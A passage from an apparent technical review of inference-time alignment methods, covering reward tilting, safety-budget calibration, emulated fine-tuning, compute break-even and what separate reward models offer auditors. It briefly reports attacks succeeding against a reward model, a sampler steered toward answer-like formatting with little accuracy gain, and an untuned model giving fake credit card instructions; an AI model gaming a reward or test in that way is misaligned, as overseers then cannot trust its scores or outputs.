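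The method is slower than best-of-64 on short answers (252 minutes against 201 for 100 dialogue prompts) and much faster on long ones (367 against 1,293 for MMLU-Pro). It needs the reward model's gradients as well as its scores. In every test, the two models came from the same family.

The researchers do not report how far GGRO moves the output from the reference policy. The closest figure is the share of inserted tokens, which was 9.7% at the threshold of 1.5. Raising the threshold to 2.5 reduced the share to 3.1%, but 38% of attacks then succeeded. As a rough estimate of the distance, suppose a 200-token response contains 19 inserted tokens and the generator gave each a probability of 1%. Forcing those tokens adds 19 × log 100, or nearly 90 nats, whereas best-of-64 is at most 3.2 nats from the reference. The true probabilities may be much higher, but the method does not limit the distance.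 A small ε², which is an average over the reference policy's own responses, therefore gives little assurance that the reward model is accurate on GGRO's text.

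## Changing the reward or the generator, and the cost compared with fine-tuning

Because the generator and the reward model are separate, an operator can mix several rewards, or derive a reward from two existing models, without retraining the generator. Whether this takes less compute than fine-tuning depends mainly on how many requests use the same reward.

### Weighted sums of rewards

Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness, r₁, and another scores brevity, r₂. An operator who cares about both can use the sum w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ as the reward. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the target becomes

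π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(w₁ r₁(y)/β) × exp(w₂ r₂(y)/β)

with one tilt for each reward. Only the sampler uses the weights, so they can change from one request to the next. The four summaries in the first section scored 0.4, 1.9, −0.7 and 1.1, and best-of-n returned the second. Say their brevity scores are 0.5, −1.0, 0.2 and 0.8. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the totals are 0.65, 1.4, −0.6 and 1.5, and the fourth summary wins. The sampler can give one reader the second summary and another reader the fourth without drawing any new text.

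Doubling both weights has the same effect as halving β, so the weights set the overall strength as well as the mix. Mixing is harder for a token-level sampler that uses soft values. The soft value of a weighted sum of rewards isn't generally the weighted sum of their soft values, as it would be with expected values, so a new mix generally needs a new value model.

### A safety budget

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) let the operator choose how much harmful text to allow, and calculate the weight on safety from that choice. With a fixed weight, the operator wouldn't know how much harmful text would remain. The method, LARA, uses a second model, trained on comparisons of harmfulness, to give each response a cost c. It aims to maximise the KL-regularised objective while keeping the average cost over all prompts at or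 below a budget τ.

The standard technique for such a limit is to charge a price λ for each unit of cost, which replaces the reward with r − λc. For a given λ, the optimum is the reward-tilted distribution for this combined reward. Raising λ never raises the average cost, so a binary search can find the right price:

1. Draw several responses from the reference policy for each prompt in a small calibration set, and score them with both models.
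2. For a trial λ, weight each prompt's responses by exp((r − λc)/β) and compute the average cost.
3. Try a higher λ if the average cost is above the budget and a lower one if it is below, halving the search interval each time.
4. Use r − λc as the score in any sampler.

The same calibration responses serve for every trial λ. If the budget already holds at λ = 0, the search stops there.

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Suppose C is harmful and has a cost of 1, while A and B have a cost of 0. At β = 1 and λ = 0, the target returns C 42% of the time. A budget of 0.10 limits this to 10%, so λ = 1 is too low (21%) and λ = 2 is slightly higher than necessary (9%). The search ends at λ = 1.88, where the target returns A, B and C with probabilities of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10.

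This λ is correct for the reward-tilted distribution. Chittepu and colleagues also apply it to best-of-n, which they treat as covered by the theory, but the theory doesn't cover best-of-n in this example. At λ = 1.88 the combined scores are 0, 1 and 1.12, so best-of-n still ranks C first and returns it whenever it appears. That happens 19% of the time with four draws and 56% with sixteen, well over the budget. The mismatch may be smaller over many varied prompts. An operator could avoid it by computing the average cost under best-of-n itself during the search.

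The budget limits the average cost across prompts, so a few prompts can have high costs if the others have low ones. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimated λ approaches the right value as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but their bound is very loose. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, β = 1 and a search up to λ = 2, reducing one error term to 0.1 takes about 670 billion responses per prompt. The argument for using a small calibration set therefore depends on the experiments.

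The experiments used the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. With best-of-n, a λ below the calibrated value exceeded the budget, and a λ above it stayed within the budget but reduced helpfulness, so the calibration worked despite the gap in the theory. On 1,024 test prompts, separate reward and cost models rated Llama with best-of-n at the calibrated λ of 0.6 as more helpful than SafeDPO, a safety variant of DPO, and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF, which fine-tunes the generator under the same kind of budget, had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The token-level methods were less helpful than the unsteered model.

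In a second evaluation, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, λ had almost no measured effect on best-of-n. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, because its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73 across methods, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. That is plausible, but the correlation alone doesn't rule out that λ changes features that cost models detect and readers would barely notice.

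### A reward from two existing models

A fine-tuned model already contains a reward. Rearranging the formula for the reward-tilted distribution gives

r(y)/β = log( π_tuned(y) / π_untuned(y) ) + log Z

and log Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it makes no difference to the target. The log-ratio is positive for responses that tuning made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. This works for any tuned model, whatever the training method, since every such model is the optimum for its own log-ratio.

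Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, use this reward to transfer tuning between models of different sizes. Emulated fine-tuning multiplies a large untuned model's next-token probabilities by the ratio from a small pair:

π(z | s) ∝ π_large(z | s) × π_small, tuned(z | s) / π_small, untuned(z | s)

In one example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model favours places, as it should, but ranks the wrong city above the right one. The large untuned model ranks the right city above the wrong one, but it also gives a high probability to his year of birth. The small pair's ratio lowers the probability of the year, and the large model's probabilities then determine the city.

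In 2023 tests on the Llama and Falcon families, with GPT-4 as judge, this recovered nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from replacing the small tuned model with a large tuned one. Using a larger tuned pair mainly improved helpfulness. Each token takes one pass through the large model and two through small ones, which is about 1.2 times the usual computation for a 70-billion-parameter generator guided by two 7-billion-parameter models. GenARM's guide takes one small pass instead of two, but it has to be trained for the purpose.

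### Changing β after training

The log-ratio can also strengthen or weaken tuning that has already happened. Suppose a developer tuned a model with penalty weight β and now wants the optimum for β/k. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derive it by raising the ratio to the power k:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × ( π_tuned(y) / π_ref(y) )ᵏ

For a single token, this amounts to adding k times the tuned model's logits to (1 − k) times the reference model's. The sampler matches the reference model at k = 0 and the tuned model at k = 1, and above 1 it amplifies the changes made by tuning. In an example with the Zephyr-7B chat model, a request for help making a fake credit card produced instructions at k = 0 and a warning at k = 1. At k = 10 the warning began to lose coherence.

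Running both models doubles decoding time and memory. Liu and colleagues found that averaging the two models' weights avoids this but performs worse. They suggest using the method mainly to find a good β and then training one model at that value, since the mixed outputs behaved much like those of retrained models. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) tries to get the same control from a single model.

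The same algebra can combine the rewards of several tuned models. If π₁ and π₂ are optimal for r₁ and r₂ with the same β and reference, and w₁ + w₂ = 1, then π₁^(w₁) · π₂^(w₂) is proportional to the target for w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) applies this idea one token at a time with greedy search.

### When the token-level combination is exact

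All these formulas are exact for complete responses, but the samplers apply them to single tokens and renormalise at each step. A response then gets its correct weight divided by the product of its per-token normalisers, so the result is exact only if that product is the same for every response. This holds for emulated fine-tuning when the two model sizes match, because the untuned probabilities cancel and every normaliser is one. Every normaliser is also one for decoding-time realignment at k = 0 and k = 1.

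Other settings introduce an error. In the two-token example, token a always leads to a reward of 1, while token b leads to a reward of 3 one time in five and 0 otherwise. Suppose a developer has a perfectly tuned model at β = 1 and wants the target for β = 0.5, so k = 2.

| Response | Reference | Tuned, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.5 | Token-level mix, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, reward 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
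| b, reward 3 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| b, reward 0 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The tuned model's first-token probabilities reflect the soft value of *b* at β = 1, which is 1.57. At β = 0.5 the soft value is 2.20, and rescaling the old probabilities cannot make up the difference. Rescaling is exact for the last token, because nothing follows it. Weakening the tuning causes a smaller error here. At k = 0.5, the mix returns *a* 43% of the time instead of the correct 49%.

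### Alignment-aware decoding

In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) choose each token by the log-ratio alone. They use a DPO-tuned model and the supervised model it was trained from. At each step, the sampler discards every token whose probability under the DPO model is less than a tenth of the most likely token's, then takes the remaining token with the highest ratio of DPO-model probability to supervised-model probability.

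Suppose three tokens have DPO probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.04 and starting probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.01, so their ratios are 0.83, 1.5 and 4. Ordinary greedy decoding takes the first token. The third has the highest ratio, but its DPO probability is below the cut-off of 0.05, so the sampler takes the second. Without the cut-off, tiny probabilities would produce huge, unreliable ratios.

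The argument for this rule is that a tuned model can still give a worse response a higher probability than a better one if the starting model strongly favoured it. Berdoz and colleagues call this an inherited bias, but it is the intended effect of the reference policy in the KL-regularised objective. The method gives up that objective to optimise reward more directly. It has no target distribution and always returns the same response to a given prompt.

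Across four Llama and Qwen models and six preference datasets, the method had a higher average reward than greedy DPO, best-of-2 and a version of decoding-time realignment in all 24 combinations. Best-of-2 takes about as much computation as the method. On two of the three datasets with a larger comparison, the method also had a higher average reward than best-of-50. GPT-4's judgments mostly matched these results, but for the smallest Qwen model on one dataset, it rated three of the four alternatives above the method.

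Forty people also made 502 pairwise judgements of a 3-billion-parameter Llama's responses. They preferred alignment-aware decoding to greedy DPO 58.7% of the time and to best-of-2 73.5% of the time. The first figure is more useful because best-of-2 was a weak baseline. It drew its candidates at random, and raters ranked it below even the greedy output of the starting model. Berdoz and colleagues report mixed results for models tuned with PPO. Alignment-aware decoding also needs a finished DPO model, so it can't replace fine-tuning.

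### A break-even calculation

To compare the one-off compute for fine-tuning with the compute per request for guided sampling, we assume an 8-billion-parameter generator, a reward model of the same size and 300-token responses. One generator pass over a response counts as one unit, and a weight update counts as three because the backward pass takes about twice the compute of the forward pass. We ignore the prompt and assume that both approaches reach the same quality. We also leave out training the reward model or guide, which both approaches need.

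Suppose reinforcement learning uses 500,000 sampled responses. Each response takes one unit of compute to generate, one to score, one to compute its probability under the frozen reference, and three for the update. Training therefore takes 3 million units, and afterwards each request takes one unit, the same as before training.

| Sampler | Extra units per request | Requests until training is cheaper |
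|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 7 | 430,000 |
| Best-of-16 | 31 | 97,000 |
| Token-level steering, 1-billion-parameter guide | 0.125 | 24 million |

A service with a million requests a day would spend more on best-of-16 in two and a half hours than on the training run. If the developer needs ten runs to find good settings, spending on best-of-16 would take about a day to match the total for those runs. If the service used a small guide instead, the extra spending would take more than three weeks to match a single run.

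Best-of-16 can take less compute than fine-tuning when there are many rewards and each gets little use. Suppose 1,000 customers each want their own reward and each send 10,000 requests. Training 1,000 generators takes 3 billion units of compute, while best-of-16 adds 310 million.

These figures count arithmetic operations, but generating text uses a GPU less fully than scoring it does, so measured GPU time is a better basis for choosing between the methods.

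### Latency, memory and access

A fine-tuned model and a token-level sampler can both show their first word immediately, though the sampler runs extra models at every token. Best-of-n and Markov chain methods show nothing until they have chosen a complete response.

The reward model also takes up memory. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter reward model needs 16 GB for its weights. Emulated fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter generator with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models raises the memory for weights from 140 to 168 GB.

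An operator without access to the generator's logits can use only methods such as best-of-n and QAlign. The log-ratio methods also need the untuned model, so they work only if the developer releases both versions.

### Steering pretrained models

A raw pretrained model is a hard test for guided sampling because it often continues a question instead of answering it. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) steers five such models with energy-based decoding, a Markov chain method close to QAlign. The method draws four responses and starts from the one with the highest score. It then makes twelve attempts to improve that response, each time cutting it at one of twelve evenly spaced points and rewriting the rest. Before comparing scores, it subtracts the mean of the first four scores and divides by their standard deviation, so the strength of steering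 adapts to each prompt.

The first two results columns below give the average score on science questions, mathematics and programming. The next two give the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests instruction following, and the last column gives the increase in time on the first group of tasks.

| Pretrained model | Tasks, unsteered | Tasks, steered | AlpacaEval, unsteered | AlpacaEval, steered | Time |
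|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 26.2% | 1.5 | 3.9 | 13× |
| Mistral 7B | 10.8% | 16.8% | 2.2 | 7.2 | 8× |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8% | 55.7% | 8.6 | 21.0 | 10× |
| Qwen3 8B | 54.4% | 63.2% | 8.8 | 44.5 | 11× |
| Olmo 3 7B | 32.9% | 53.8% | 14.6 | 28.2 | 22× |

Every model improved, but the paper's measurements differ on how much. In its main results, Qwen2.5's score on Math500 rose 16 points, from 55.8% to 72.0%. In a separate check of answer formats, it rose two points, from 62.8% to 64.8%. In that check, the share of Llama 3's solutions with a properly marked final answer rose from 3.2% to 28.5%, while its accuracy rose only from 1.6% to 4.2%. For Llama, the reward model mostly steered the sampler toward text that looks like an answer. This may be why a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters did about as well as one with 8 billion.

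Wang and colleagues report that steering closes much of the gap to the fine-tuned versions of these models and occasionally matches them. Their only other baselines are unsteered sampling and power sampling, which sharpens the generator's own distribution without a reward model and was slower and usually worse than steering. They don't compare steering with best-of-n. Twelve rewrites of about half a response, plus the first four responses, take as much generation as best-of-10, so the results don't show whether the chain does better than best-of-10 would.

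The proof that the chain preserves the reward-tilted distribution also has a gap. It assumes that the choice of cut doesn't depend on the response, but the cut points depend on the response's length. A 120-token response has cuts at every tenth token. If the sampler cuts it after 50 tokens and the new version has 90 tokens, the new cuts come every 7.5 tokens and none falls at 50, so the chain can't make the reverse move that the proof relies on. QAlign's correction for length deals with a similar problem.

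Comparisons between guided sampling and fine-tuning have given mixed results. Safe-RLHF beat the frozen-generator methods, while QAlign narrowly beat a DPO model but used 1,024 samples per question, far more than would be practical for an ordinary service. These are all research experiments on open-weight models, and they don't show whether commercial developers use guided sampling in their products.

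### Training a generator for its sampler

A developer can also distill guided sampling into a new generator by training it to imitate the output of best-of-n, so that one draw is roughly as good as the best of n. BoNBoN, the training method in Gui and colleagues' paper, and BOND, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, both do this. The simplest form would draw and score 16 responses for each of 50,000 prompts and train on the highest-scoring ones, which would take 1.75 million of the units above. Using the new generator instead of best-of-16 would save that much after about 56,000 requests. The new generator is tied to one n and one reward, including the reward model's errors.

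Other methods keep the selection step and train the generator to suit it. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A response is a number y between 0 and 1. Some users have the reward 1 − y², which is highest at 0, and others have 1 − (1 − y)², which is highest at 1. Training on the average of the two rewards produces a generator that always outputs 0.5, which gives both groups a reward of 0.75. Best-of-n can't improve on this because all the candidates are the same.

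If the sampler will draw two candidates and choose between them using each user's own reward, the best generator instead spreads its answers evenly from 0 to 1. A single draw from this generator gives an average reward of only 0.67, but best-of-2 gives 0.83. With four candidates, the best generator puts more of its answers near 0 and 1, and best-of-4 gives about 0.95.

The training method adapts GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses per prompt. It replaces each response's reward with how much the average reward after selection would change if that response became slightly more likely. When scores are uniform between 0 and 1, this is the score to the power n, apart from a constant, where n is the number of candidates. With n = 4, a score of 0.9 counts as 0.66 and a score of 0.5 as only 0.06, since a mediocre candidate is rarely selected. Takakura and colleagues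 prove that the method converges quickly to the optimum for best-of-n. The proof treats the policy as a free probability distribution, so it doesn't cover the difficulty of training a network's weights.

Takakura and colleagues tested their method on a 7-billion-parameter model with separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, using larger reward models as judges. With best-of-4, the new generator balanced the two rewards better than one trained on their weighted sum, but without selection it had no advantage. The earlier InfAlign framework has the same aim, but Takakura and colleagues point out that its training method handles only one reward, measures success by win rate and works only with samplers like best-of-n.

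### What separation gives an overseer

A separate reward model is easier to inspect than a preference stored in a generator's weights. An auditor can run it on fixed pairs of responses and check, for example, whether it ranks a long wrong answer above a short correct one. The operator can log every candidate, its score and the final choice to trace a bad output to a bad score or a lack of good candidates. The operator can also remove a faulty reward model the same day, whereas a generator trained on its scores would need retraining. This advantage is weaker for log-ratio rewards, where the score comes from two language models and replacing the reward means finding or training another pair.

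Passing such an audit doesn't show that the combined system is safe. Stronger steering or a new generator changes the text that the reward model scores, so an auditor has to repeat the tests on the full system's responses.

Guided sampling also leaves the generator unchanged. If it could write instructions for a fake credit card before, it still can, and anyone with the weights can run it without the sampler. A software fault that skips the scoring step would likewise produce unguided output. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes what the weights produce by default, though further training may undo this.
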